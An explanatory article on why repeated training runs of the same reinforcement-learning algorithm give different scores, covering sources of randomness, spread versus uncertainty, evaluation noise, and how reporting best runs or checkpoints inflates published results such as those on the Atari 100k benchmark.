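# Separating consistent performance from lucky runs in reinforcement-learning evaluation

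## Why runs of the same algorithm give different scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated or real robot. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then changes and gives back a number, the reward, which defines the agent's goal, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as one full game, and the total reward from an episode is the agent's return. Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the source of most of the evidence on this subject, a neural network either holds the policy or estimates how good each action is, and training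 changes the network's weights.

Training the same algorithm on the same task twice often produces one agent that performs noticeably better than the other, even when only the random seed changes. A published score may therefore reflect a few lucky runs rather than the algorithm's usual performance.

### Runs, scores and rollouts

A run is one complete training of an algorithm from scratch on one task, and it produces one trained policy. "Algorithm" here includes the settings, such as the learning rate and network size. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each trained agent to one rat. Researchers put individual rats through a maze to learn about the subspecies, and a single rat gives them little evidence about it.

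A run's score is a number that summarises it, usually the final policy's average return over many episodes. Some researchers average over the whole of training instead, which also gives an agent credit for learning quickly. Points in different games aren't comparable, so researchers who combine tasks use normalised scores, which rescale each score relative to two reference values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) explains that for Atari video games, random play counts as 0 and an average human as 1. If random play earns 200 points and a human earns 1,200, an agent with 700 points has a normalised score of 0.5.

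A rollout is one execution of a fixed, trained policy, for an episode or a set number of steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. A researcher who trains one agent and lets it play 100 episodes has 100 rollouts but only one run, which is good evidence about that policy but very little about the algorithm. In the one setting where Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) checked, in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, luck in the test episodes explained little of the difference between runs, because the variation from testing each agent on a limited number of episodes was small compared with the variation between agents.

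A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. The generator's output looks random, but the seed determines it completely, so the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. Researchers usually make runs differ by changing the seed.

### Where the randomness enters

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) separates five sources of randomness that most deep reinforcement-learning programs share. The network starts from random weights, so two agents differ before either has observed anything. Exploration adds chance during training, because an agent must sometimes try actions its current policy does not favour in order to discover better ones. In deep Q-learning (DQN), the algorithm the paper studied, the agent acts at random with a probability that starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 over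 the first million frames of play. The environment may also be random. One version of the standard Atari test bed, for example, uses "sticky actions", which means that a quarter of the time it repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one the agent chose. For physical robots, *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) lists sensor delays as another source. The order of the data also varies, because DQN stores its last million experiences and learns from small batches drawn from them at random.

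Hardware is the only source of variation outside the algorithm. Training usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum across many parallel threads. The threads may finish in a different order each time, and because the processor rounds after every addition, the order can change the last digits of the result.

To measure the effect of each source alone, Nagarajan and colleagues wrote a version of DQN that controlled all five, then let one vary at a time. Each group consisted of five runs on the Atari game Breakout, and each run's final policy played 100 episodes. In the table, the standard deviation (defined exactly below) measures how far the five scores typically lie from their mean, and the relative standard deviation expresses this as a percentage of the mean.

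| What differed between the five runs | Where it enters | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Order of the data | each draw from the store of experiences | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | every numerical operation on the processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% |
| Exploration | the agent's choice of actions in training | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% |
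| Environment (sticky actions) | what happens after each action | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | before training starts | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% |

With every source of randomness fixed, the five runs produced networks with identical weights. Letting any one source vary was enough to make the runs differ. The order of the rows is less reliable, because five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish that initial weights matter more than exploration. When they scored each run by its best checkpoint instead of its last, the figure for the order of the data rose from 6.7% to 21.5%, because one network had scored over 200 at some point. The mean in the environment row is low because only those agents played with sticky actions, which in effect makes it a different game.

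### How small differences grow

Rounding errors in the last digits can move a final score by 12% because a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data. As Patterson and colleagues point out, the quality of that data depends on what the agent has learned before. In supervised learning, a network learns from a fixed set of examples with the right answers attached, so a slightly wrong update doesn't change the remaining examples.

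Suppose two agents are identical except for a tiny difference in their weights. They choose the same actions until they reach a state where two actions look almost equally good, and the difference makes one agent choose differently. That agent reaches a state the other never saw, then stores the experience and learns from it. This shifts its policy slightly, which leads it to more unfamiliar states. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect, and their GPU group shows it fairly clearly. The five agents in that group had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps because the rounding differences were still too small to change an action. After that, their scores drifted further apart as training went on.

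The feedback loop between an agent's behavior and its training data can also reinforce a bad policy. In a small test environment with a cliff, Patterson and colleagues saw some DQN agents get stuck in a corner in every episode and never learn to find the goal, while a few others learned to jump off the cliff immediately. An agent that spends its training in a corner collects data about the corner, and little of that data can help it learn to leave.

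Supervised learning also varies from run to run, though usually less than reinforcement learning. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers with the same initial weights and data order, and the results still varied because of the GPU. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated two image-classification tasks and one object-detection task 100 times each. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs was at most 5% of the possible range. For four reinforcement-learning algorithms on 21 simulated control tasks, the same gap averaged between 12% and 29%.

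Bjorck and colleagues found that initial weights and first experiences did not determine which runs failed. They trained an agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images, with 40 seeds on each of five tasks. On the walking task, several runs had made no progress after 500 of the 1,000 episodes, and most of these never did. To test whether the start was responsible, they drew ten combinations of initial weights and starting experience for each task and launched two runs from each, with all other randomness independent. If the start had decided the outcome, the two runs in a pair would have tended to succeed or fail together, but the correlation between their scores was close to zero.

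This finding is compatible with the Breakout experiment, in which initial weights produced the widest relative spread. Changing the initial weights while everything else stays fixed changes the course of a run, but so does changing almost anything else, so the spread doesn't show that some initial weights are good and others bad. When the other sources of randomness also vary, the initial weights predict almost nothing about the score.

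In the failed runs, the network's raw outputs grew so large that they reached the flat part of the function that squeezes them into the permitted range of actions, where almost no learning signal passes back. All runs seemed to suffer from this at first, and most escaped. Bjorck and colleagues cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks to less than a third of its original value by rescaling the features in the network's next-to-last layer and making some further changes. When Tanaka and Mahmood applied the same rescaling to two other widely used algorithms, it narrowed the spread for PPO but generally left it unchanged or wider for SAC. Still, Bjorck and colleagues' result suggests that a good part of the variation comes from particular algorithms, which people can improve, and not just from learning by trial and error.

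### A seed is not a run

A seed determines only the random numbers that the program draws, although researchers, who number their runs by seed, often speak as if it determined the whole run. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER, an algorithm designed to learn Atari games from two to three hours of play, 100 times with 100 different seeds, then repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds. If a seed fixed its run, each score in the first set would have matched its partner in the second. The correlation between the two sets was quite small, which they attributed to non-deterministic GPU operations. On this evidence, a seed that gives DER a good score once may well give a poor score the next time.

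With enough care, researchers can make the seed determine the run. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) does this for Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. Usually the agent and the simulator are separate programs that exchange messages with varying delays. GzDRL runs both in one process, so every action takes effect at the next physics step. Haridevan and colleagues trained an agent to keep a simulated drone hovering. In five runs with the same seed, the learning curves and saved checkpoints were identical, and the final return was 18.43 with a standard deviation of 0.00. Five runs with different seeds gave a final return of 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, and no two sets of checkpoints matched.

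Exact repetition of this kind lets other people re-examine a surprising result without wondering whether chance has altered it, and it makes faults in the program easier to find. But it does not show how the algorithm does with other seeds, because five runs with one seed are the same run repeated. The standard deviation of zero shows only that the simulator and computer repeat exactly. The standard deviation of 1.27 reflects variation in the algorithm's results, and probably understates it, because Haridevan and colleagues kept the environment's seed fixed in both groups. In the Breakout experiment, the fully controlled version scored 146.7 every time, and anyone with the same program and machine could have confirmed the figure. But the configuration was a lucky one, since the average was only 108.6 with new initial weights and nothing else changed. Even confirming the score depends on the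 machine. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on a second computer, with a different GPU, operating system and library versions, it produced a different learning curve.

Varying only the training seed can also miss much of the variation in scores. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three independent draws of training data with eight training seeds and divided the variance of the results among its sources. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most came from the draw of data and from differences between runs that neither factor explained. If the experiment had used only one draw of data, the eight seeds would have made the method look more consistent than it was.

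### Spread and uncertainty

How widely an algorithm's scores vary between runs is easily confused with how precisely those runs estimate its average score. The invented scores below show the difference. Each algorithm has ten runs on the same task.

| | Final scores of ten runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 68, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74, 75, 76, 77, 79 | 73.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 71.1 to 75.9 |
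| Algorithm B | 5, 12, 60, 85, 90, 94, 96, 98, 99, 101 | 74.0 | 36.5 | 11.5 | 47.9 to 100.1 |

The two algorithms behave quite differently, although their means nearly agree and a paper that reported only means would make them look equal. No run of B scored near B's mean. Seven of B's runs beat every run of A, and the other three scored below every run of A, two of them so far below that the agent evidently learned very little.

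The standard deviation measures spread. For n runs with scores x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, it is

s = √[ ((x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²) / (n − 1) ].

The spread of scores across runs is a property of the algorithm on a given task. More runs make the estimate of that spread more accurate but don't tend to make it smaller.

The standard error, s/√n, measures how uncertain the estimated mean is. Halving it takes four times as many runs. It is used to compute a confidence interval, a range built so that, over repeated experiments, it contains the true mean at a stated rate, such as 95%. The true mean is the average that an unlimited number of runs would give. A common method, described by Patterson and colleagues, is to take the mean plus or minus t times the standard error, where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the number of runs. For a 95% interval, t is 4.303 with three runs,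 2.262 with ten and 1.962 with a thousand. The resulting interval is 73.5 ± 2.4 for A and 74.0 ± 26.1 for B.

Suppose somebody trains B a thousand times, and the mean and standard deviation stay the same. The interval for the mean narrows to 74.0 ± 2.3, slightly tighter than the one for A after ten runs. But B is no more reliable than before, and about one run in five still fails. A reader who took the narrow interval as a sign of consistency would be wrong. This mistake is easy to make because papers commonly draw standard errors or confidence intervals as a shaded band around a learning curve, where they look just like a display of spread. Tanaka and Mahmood call it a misuse to report uncertainty as if it were variation, and warn that it can hide large differences between runs.

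The figures for B also need caution. Student's method assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, which B's clearly do not, and its interval extends to a mean of 100.1, which only one run in ten exceeded. The standard deviation is also a poor summary of B, because the band of one standard deviation around the mean, from 37.5 to 110.5, excludes both failed runs and includes scores that no run achieved. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same problem in real data when they ran PPO 100 times on a task in which the agent must swing up a pendulum. About 30% of the runs failed, and their scores fell outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean.

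## How much results change when only the seed changes

### Ten runs split into two groups

Changing only the seed can make runs of one algorithm look like runs of two different algorithms. Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained it ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body must run forward, using the best settings they had found and changing only the seed. They then randomly split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves were far apart, and the difference was statistically significant in a t-test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

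A two-sample t-test divides the gap between two averages by the uncertainty in that gap, estimated from the spread within each group. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same source, and researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. A reader who thought the two curves came from different algorithms would have declared a clear winner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) shows the same comparison with identical values of t and p, so the two papers most likely report a single experiment rather than a result and its replication. When Islam and colleagues repeated the comparison on Hopper, where a one-legged body must hop forward, they got t = 2.22 and p = 0.18, which isn't significant.

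Henderson and colleagues compared two groups drawn from the same ten runs of one algorithm. Both groups share one distribution by construction, so the conclusion that variation between runs is enough to create statistically different distributions can't be literally right. Any significant difference between the groups is a false positive, which raises the question of how easily such false positives arise.

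Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and even a very consistent algorithm has a split in which the groups appear to differ significantly. Algorithm A in the invented data had ten scores between 68 and 79. Its five lowest runs average 70.8 and its five highest 76.2, and a t-test on those two groups gives t = 4.4 and p of about 0.002, close to the published value. A random draw would produce this split only once in 126 times. But a correct test with a 5% threshold gives a false positive one time in twenty, so about six of the 126 splits should be significant on average, and a researcher free to choose the split could publish one of them. Islam and colleagues describe their grouping as random and report one split per task. There is no sign that they searched for it, but one split can't show how often comparing two groups of five runs gives a misleading result.

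The way Islam and colleagues computed the test also matters. A footnote describes an average of two-sample t-tests over the whole of training, and the reported results fit this. With five runs in each group, a single test with t = −9.09 would give p of about 0.00002, far below the reported 0.0016. Another comparison in the same paper pairs t = −0.13 with p = 0.23, although a single t so close to zero would give p of about 0.9. Apparently they averaged t and p separately over many points on the curves, and an averaged p no longer has the meaning of a p-value. The many points also add little evidence, because a run that is ahead after 2,000 iterations is usually still ahead after 2,001, so the tests mostly repeat one comparison of five runs with five.

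The t value is oddly large. With five scores per group, t can't exceed about 5.7 in magnitude unless every run in one group scores above every run in the other. An average of −9.09 therefore implies complete separation for at least part of training, and at any given moment only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five produces that. Either the random draw was extreme, or the tests compared something other than one score per run. Islam and colleagues mention a t-test on rollouts for a different comparison, and counting rollouts as separate runs would inflate t.

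The experiment shows that two five-run averages can differ greatly when only the seeds change, which is a good reason not to trust five-run averages. The figure of 0.0016 doesn't measure how strong that reason is, or how often five-run comparisons give the wrong result.

The variation between runs depends heavily on the algorithm and the task. Henderson and colleagues also ran several algorithms five times each and computed 95% confidence intervals for their mean returns. On Hopper, TRPO averaged 2,965 with an interval from 2,854 to 3,076, while DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, averaged 1,632 with an interval from 607 to 2,370. Bjorck and colleagues report results for a single algorithm on 21 simulated control tasks. The standard deviation between runs ranged from about 1% of the mean on the least variable task to 74% on the most variable, with a median of 12%.

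### The shapes of score distributions

A standard deviation is easiest to interpret when scores follow a bell curve, and reinforcement-learning scores often don't. Agarwal and colleagues trained agents 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found score distributions that were skewed, heavy-tailed or two-peaked. A skewed distribution stretches further to one side than the other. Algorithm B's scores stretch further towards the low end, which pulls their mean down to 74 even though half the runs scored 94 or more. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme scores are much more common than in a bell curve, so one unusual run can move the average a long way. Two peaks typically mean that runs end in one of two ways, for example with the agent either learning the task or getting stuck.

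For two-peaked scores, the mean and the standard deviation together leave out something essential. Suppose a share q of runs fails with score f and the rest succeed with score g. Then

mean = g − q(g − f), and standard deviation = (g − f) · √(q(1 − q)).

The standard deviation combines how often runs fail with how badly they fail, and it doesn't distinguish rare failures from rare successes. Suppose one algorithm scores 92 in 80% of runs and 2 in the rest, while another scores 56 in 80% of runs and 146 in the rest. Both have a mean of 74 and a standard deviation of 36, but the first usually works and sometimes collapses, while the second is usually mediocre and has its average raised by a few lucky runs. A plot of the individual scores shows the difference.

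### Differences between policies and noise in measuring them

Scores can vary for at least two reasons. The trained policies may differ in quality, and each policy's measured score may be off because the researcher tested it on a limited number of episodes. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) studied both in *Let's Play Again*. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained policy play 100 games and plotted all the scores.

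In some cases, the ten policies for a game had nearly the same wide distribution of scores. A researcher who sampled a few games from each would have seen differences between runs that came only from luck in play. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled the scores of all ten policies, which means the policies themselves differed. On Q\*bert, single policies trained with the algorithm A2C had two peaks, and the mean of 2,425 was among the scores the agents reached least often. The other two algorithms showed no such double peak, so the game alone doesn't explain it. On Breakout, scores covered almost the whole range possible in the first level, yet the summary of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2 looks very precise. If that standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, the precision applies to those ten policies and not to the algorithm.

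Bjorck and colleagues write the two sources as a formula. With R runs and S test episodes per run, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

σ²(runs) / R + σ²(episodes) / (R · S).

Here σ²(runs) is the variance between the true averages of the trained policies, and σ²(episodes) is the variance between episodes of one policy. Adding runs shrinks both terms, while adding episodes per run shrinks only the second. In their experiments with ten episodes per run, noise from the episodes made up well under 1% of the variance on the walking task and about a third on reacher, where a simulated arm must touch a target. Even on reacher, testing each policy on 100 episodes instead of ten would have reduced the standard error by only about 16%.

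Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, took this separation further in a small environment called XLand-MiniGrid. The agent moves on a 7 × 7 grid, sees only the 5 × 5 area in front of it, and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca compared agents that used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, with agents that used an MLP, a plain network without memory. Each type was trained with the same 30 seeds, and every final policy was tested once on the same 64 maps. The LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of the maps on average and the MLP on 58.9%.

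He then had the saved policies play the same maps three more times. The weights and maps didn't change, but the agents choose actions by drawing from probabilities, and he gave those draws new random numbers. This let him split each outcome into parts:

outcome = overall average + seed + map + seed × map + noise.

The seed part covers real differences in quality between trained policies. The map part is the difficulty of a map for every policy, and the seed × map part allows a policy to be unusually good or bad on particular maps. The noise is whatever changes when the same policy plays the same map again. Since all runs faced the same 64 maps, the general difficulty of a map doesn't create differences between them. The variance between the runs' measured scores is therefore

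V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map) / 64 + σ²(noise) / 64.

For the MLP, this comes to 0.00320 + 0.00029 + 0.00205 = 0.00554, so noise accounts for 37% of the variance between its runs. The share was 16% for the LSTM and 25% for the gap between the two agents trained with the same seed. Most of the variation in final scores therefore came from real differences between policies, but the noise was large enough to change some rankings. When Reveron-Fonseca compared two repeat tests of the same policies, the scores correlated at 0.81 for the LSTM and 0.70 for the MLP. Both correlations would be 1 if testing added no noise.

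Noise had a much larger effect on a yes-or-no summary of the same runs. The study counted a run as having acquired the task when it reached at least 75% success at two checkpoints in a row, each tested on 32 maps. 26 of the 30 LSTM runs met this criterion. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the same checkpoints with new random numbers for the actions, the classification changed for 8 of the 30. He attributed 76% of the variance in the classification to evaluation noise, though that share is very uncertain with only 30 runs. Much of this sensitivity comes from using a threshold. If a policy truly succeeds 75% of the time, its measured rate over 32 episodes has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so chance largely determines whether the measured rate reaches 75%.

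These shares apply only to one task, one training algorithm and two small networks, but the method can be used in other settings because replaying saved policies takes little compute compared with training new ones. Researchers can use it to decide whether to add more runs or more test episodes next. It doesn't explain why one agent is better. The LSTM was ahead of the MLP on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other, but most of its advantage disappeared in a second set of experiments, where the MLP also received the current time step as an input.

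### Whether the variation is inherent

In 2021, Bjorck and colleagues asked whether the real differences between policies are an unavoidable part of reinforcement learning. They mainly suspected failed runs. On some tasks, a few runs that learned nothing dominated the variance, although the paper gives no percentage. In the invented data, removing algorithm B's two worst runs reduces its standard deviation from 36.5 to 13.3 and its variance by 87%.

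On the walking task, the original agent had a mean score of 769 and a standard deviation of 350, while an improved version had a mean of 964 and almost no spread. The formula for two-peaked scores reproduces the original agent's figures if just under a quarter of its runs scored about 140 and the rest about 964. Real scores don't fall on two exact values, but under this rough approximation, almost all the variance comes from failed runs.

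Bjorck and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the variation between seeds before they found the oversized network outputs described earlier. They tested whether small mistakes sharply lower the score by replacing a growing share of a good policy's actions with random ones, and the score fell gradually. They also tested whether some agents never learn to interpret the camera images. When they started runs with the image-processing weights of a successful agent, the average standard deviation over five tasks stayed between 174 and 188, compared with 181 before.

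The changes that worked kept the network's outputs in a useful range. The modified agent in the table combines three of them: rescaling the features in the next-to-last layer, adding a small penalty for large outputs, and doing some extra training on images at the start. Each row covers 40 runs of each version.

| Task | Original mean | Original standard deviation | Modified mean | Modified standard deviation |
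|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (walking) | 769.1 | 350.1 | 964.2 | 6.2 |
| Finger (turning an object) | 278.6 | 221.2 | 653.5 | 183.1 |
| Reacher (touching a target) | 678.0 | 167.3 | 893.4 | 120.0 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 176.2 | 90.3 | 231.1 | 40.8 |
| Acrobot (swinging up) | 122.0 | 76.0 | 227.7 | 59.0 |
| Average | 404.8 | 181.0 | 594.0 | 81.8 |

The average standard deviation fell by more than half, but the walking task accounts for about 70% of that drop. On the other four tasks, the average fell from 139 to 101. Much of the remaining variation occurred on tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent receives no reward until it happens to succeed. Bjorck and colleagues traced part of this variation to a common safeguard, in which the agent keeps two estimates of how good an action is and learns from the lower one. An estimate stuck at zero can therefore keep the other low. Learning from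 the average of the two, together with more training on images, cut the standard deviation from 321.5 to 29.4 on one balancing task.

Several other standard remedies did little or made things worse. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, raised the average standard deviation slightly and lowered the mean. Spectral normalisation reduced the standard deviation to 105 but also cut the mean from 405 to 279. A small spread is useful only if the scores are good. In a more extreme case from the paper, with a learning rate 30 times higher than usual, the original agent's standard deviation on the walking task was only 6.4 because its mean score was just 25.5.

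Returns also vary within a single run. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied how one more update changes a policy. They took 600 checkpoints from three algorithms on simulated control tasks. From each checkpoint they made 1,000 separate single updates, each using a different batch of data, and measured the return of every resulting policy. The policies and the simulator were deterministic and every episode began in the same state, so any difference in return came from the update.

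For many checkpoints, up to roughly 10% of the updates led to an unexpectedly poor return, which the study defines as less than half the most common one. A simulated walker whose policy had just changed slightly would move almost exactly like its successful counterpart, then suddenly misstep and fall. Checkpoints with similar average returns differed greatly in how often these failures occurred. For a policy prone to them, the final score depends partly on which update came last. That could widen the spread between runs even if all of them had learned equally well.

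Rahn and colleagues also blended the weights of pairs of policies in varying proportions. When both policies came from the same run, the blends almost always kept working, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated the pair. With policies from different runs, the return often collapsed at some proportions. The researchers suggest that each run specialises in its own family of behaviours. If so, two runs with equal scores may have learned quite different ways of moving.

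To make fragile policies safer, the researchers tested each proposed update before accepting it. They tried many possible next updates from the new policy, averaged the worst returns, and rejected the proposed update if that average had dropped too far. Across 40 updates, this reduced the risk of sudden failure more than ordinary training did. The experiment started from policies that were already trained, so it doesn't show whether the procedure would make complete training runs more alike. The procedure also needs many test episodes for every update.

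According to *Moments Matter* (2026), keeping the spread of returns after an update narrow can make training more stable, but measuring the spread directly takes a lot of computation for complex tasks. The paper proposes an indirect method. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated random changes to their weights 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as policies trained with PPO did, depending on the measure. Evolution strategies try out many randomly altered copies of a network and move towards the better ones. The result is evidence that fragility depends on the training method, though a policy that withstands altered weights may still come from an algorithm whose runs differ widely.

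## What reporting the best runs does to a result

A researcher who trains an algorithm ten times gets ten different scores and has to turn them into a published result. The average score is an estimate of how well the algorithm usually does. The best score depends on luck and the number of runs, so it tends to rise with more runs even if the algorithm stays the same.

### Four places where a maximum can enter

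Picking the best is easiest to recognise across runs, when a researcher trains with several seeds and reports the best run or the average of the best few. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues called this "not uncommon" in recent papers. They cited two influential examples, the 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues that introduced the algorithm A3C and the 2017 paper by Wu and colleagues that introduced ACKTR.

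Researchers can also pick the best score within a single run. Performance falls as well as rises during training, so a researcher who tests ten checkpoints and reports the highest score will usually publish a better number than one who tests only the final policy. Agarwal and colleagues list several papers that reported the highest score, including one of Agarwal's own earlier papers and the 2015 paper that made DQN famous.

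Researchers also choose an algorithm's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), often by trying many combinations and reporting the best score. Developers of a new method may try dozens of variants and publish the best one. The reported score is then the highest of many noisy scores, even if each is an unbiased average over several runs.

Reporting only the top runs distorts the spread as well as the average. In the invented data, the best five runs of algorithm B average 97.6, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Algorithm A's standard deviation over all ten runs is 3.4, so a reader comparing the two would think B was the more consistent algorithm.

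### How far the best run lies above the average

If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent runs is

expected best = μ + c(N) · σ,

where c(N) depends only on the number of runs. It is 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The increase slows down but never stops. If one laboratory trains an algorithm five times and another trains it a hundred times, their best scores will typically lie more than one standard deviation apart.

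The last two columns of the table give the expected best score among N runs drawn at random, without replacement, from the ten runs of A or B.

| Runs drawn (N) | c(N) for a bell curve | Expected best, algorithm A | Expected best, algorithm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 76.6 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 77.7 | 99.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 79.0 | 101.0 |

The figures for A and B require no assumption about the shape of the distribution. There are 120 ways to choose three runs out of ten, and the expected best is the average of the highest score in each. B's top score of 101 is the highest in 36 of them, 99 in 28 and 98 in 21. A score of 60 is the highest in only one, where the other two runs scored 5 and 12.

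The means of A and B differ by 0.5 points, but their expected best of three differs by 21. With bell-shaped scores, the gap between the expected bests of two algorithms is

(μ_B − μ_A) + c(N) · (σ_B − σ_A).

The second term is larger for an algorithm whose scores vary more, and it can outweigh a lower mean. Suppose one algorithm has a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 15, while another has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. The first is worse on average, but its best score in five runs would be about 112, compared with about 106 for the second. Taking the maximum discards the low scores, so failing in some runs barely affects an algorithm's reported result.

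Suppose a researcher draws three runs of each invented algorithm and compares the averages. B wins about 47% of the time, because a single run at 5 or 12 pulls its average below A's. If the researcher compares the best runs instead, B wins whenever at least one of its three runs succeeded, which happens in 119 of the 120 possible draws.

The bell-curve formula overestimates B's expected best of three because B's good runs cluster just below 100. It gives about 105, higher than any score B achieved. For an algorithm with a few exceptionally high scores, the best run can instead be much further above the mean than the formula predicts.

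### The case for reporting the best run

A user who needs one good policy can train several and keep the best, and may not care how many runs failed because those policies are never used. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who solve optimisation problems by random variation and selection, made this argument well before deep reinforcement learning existed. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) quotes Eiben and Jelasity, who held that in practice people often want the best solution from a number of runs or days, which makes average performance less relevant. *Evolutionary Computing*, an overview of the field, distinguishes two uses. For a design problem, where one very good solution is enough, it considers a high standard deviation desirable if the average is not too bad. For daily work such as control or scheduling, it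 requires a good average and a small standard deviation.

In *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, Birattari and Dorigo (2007) set out to refute the main argument for reporting the best result. According to *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms*, they called it "perfectly legitimate" to run an algorithm N times and use the best outcome. But they objected to using the best result as a measure of performance, because another researcher cannot reproduce it.

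Agarwal and colleagues take up the same dispute for reinforcement learning. If A is an algorithm, then "train A five times and keep the best policy" is a different algorithm, which they would write as A⁵. The outcome of A⁵ is also random, so claims about it require repeating the whole procedure, and ten runs of A⁵ take fifty trainings of A. Comparisons with other methods should also count all five trainings in each run of A⁵. Patterson and colleagues apply the same principle to tuning in simulated environments, where they count the hyperparameter search as part of the algorithm and include it in the algorithm's total computation.

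By this standard, defenders of best-run reporting have a reasonable argument about algorithm B. Over the 120 possible draws of three runs, B's best score has a mean of 97.5 and a standard deviation of only 4.9. Someone who can train three times and tell which policy came out best should prefer B to A. But a robot that has to learn once, during deployment, gets a single draw from B's ten scores, two of which are close to zero.

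Identifying the best policy is harder in reinforcement learning than in many optimisation problems, where a program can often calculate a design's quality exactly. A policy's measured score depends partly on luck in the test episodes, and the highest score probably benefited from good luck. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world experiment, this luck accounted for 37% of the variance between runs of the network without memory. If the scores were normally distributed, the best of its 30 runs would score about 15 percentage points above the average and lose about 6 of those points on a second test.

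A researcher can remove this error by choosing the policy on one set of episodes and measuring it on another. Suppose she trains five policies, tests each on 20 episodes and keeps the one with the highest score. She then tests that policy on 100 new episodes, publishes only the new average, and reports how much training all five policies required. The new average is a fair measure of that policy, but it does not estimate how the algorithm usually performs or what another five training runs would yield. To estimate the latter, she could repeat the procedure, or train a larger pool of runs and average over its subsets, as in the table for A and B. Similarly, if she picks one checkpoint from every run, retests it on new episodes and averages over all the runs, she has a valid measurement of training with checkpoint selection.

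*Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* proposes measuring peak performance with quantiles instead of the best score. A quantile is the score that a given share of runs reach. If a share p of runs reach a score, the chance that at least one of n runs reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten runs therefore have a 94% chance of producing at least one result as good as the top quarter. Three of B's ten runs scored 98 or more, so a user who trained B three times would have roughly a 66% chance of getting such a policy. A quantile doesn't climb as the number of runs grows, so another laboratory can check it.

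Reporting the maximum does no harm when a paper prints it beside the other scores, because readers who see B's 101 next to its 5 can tell that B is unreliable. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for research on choosing and configuring algorithms, recommends reporting several descriptive statistics, including the mean, quartiles, minimum and maximum.

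### Two Atari results scored by a maximum

The Atari 100k benchmark tests how well an agent can learn each of 26 Atari games from 100,000 steps of play. Agarwal and colleagues examined two methods, CURL and SUNRISE, whose published scores on it involved taking a maximum. Both had used DER, the algorithm for learning from little play mentioned earlier, as their baseline. Agarwal and colleagues had trained DER 100 times on every game, so they could score it by either method's rules. Under their own standard rule, which was simpler, a run's score was its average return over 100 episodes played after training.

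CURL adds a second learning task, in which the network must recognise altered copies of the same screen image. Its developers evaluated the agent ten times during training and reported the maximum. Taking the maximum raises the score because the policy gets better and worse as it trains, and because each evaluation is partly luck. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in this way, the result was far above CURL's published scores. They also trained CURL 100 times from its released code and applied the standard rule to both methods. Using the median over games, they found strong evidence that DER was better, whereas the published scores had put CURL ahead.

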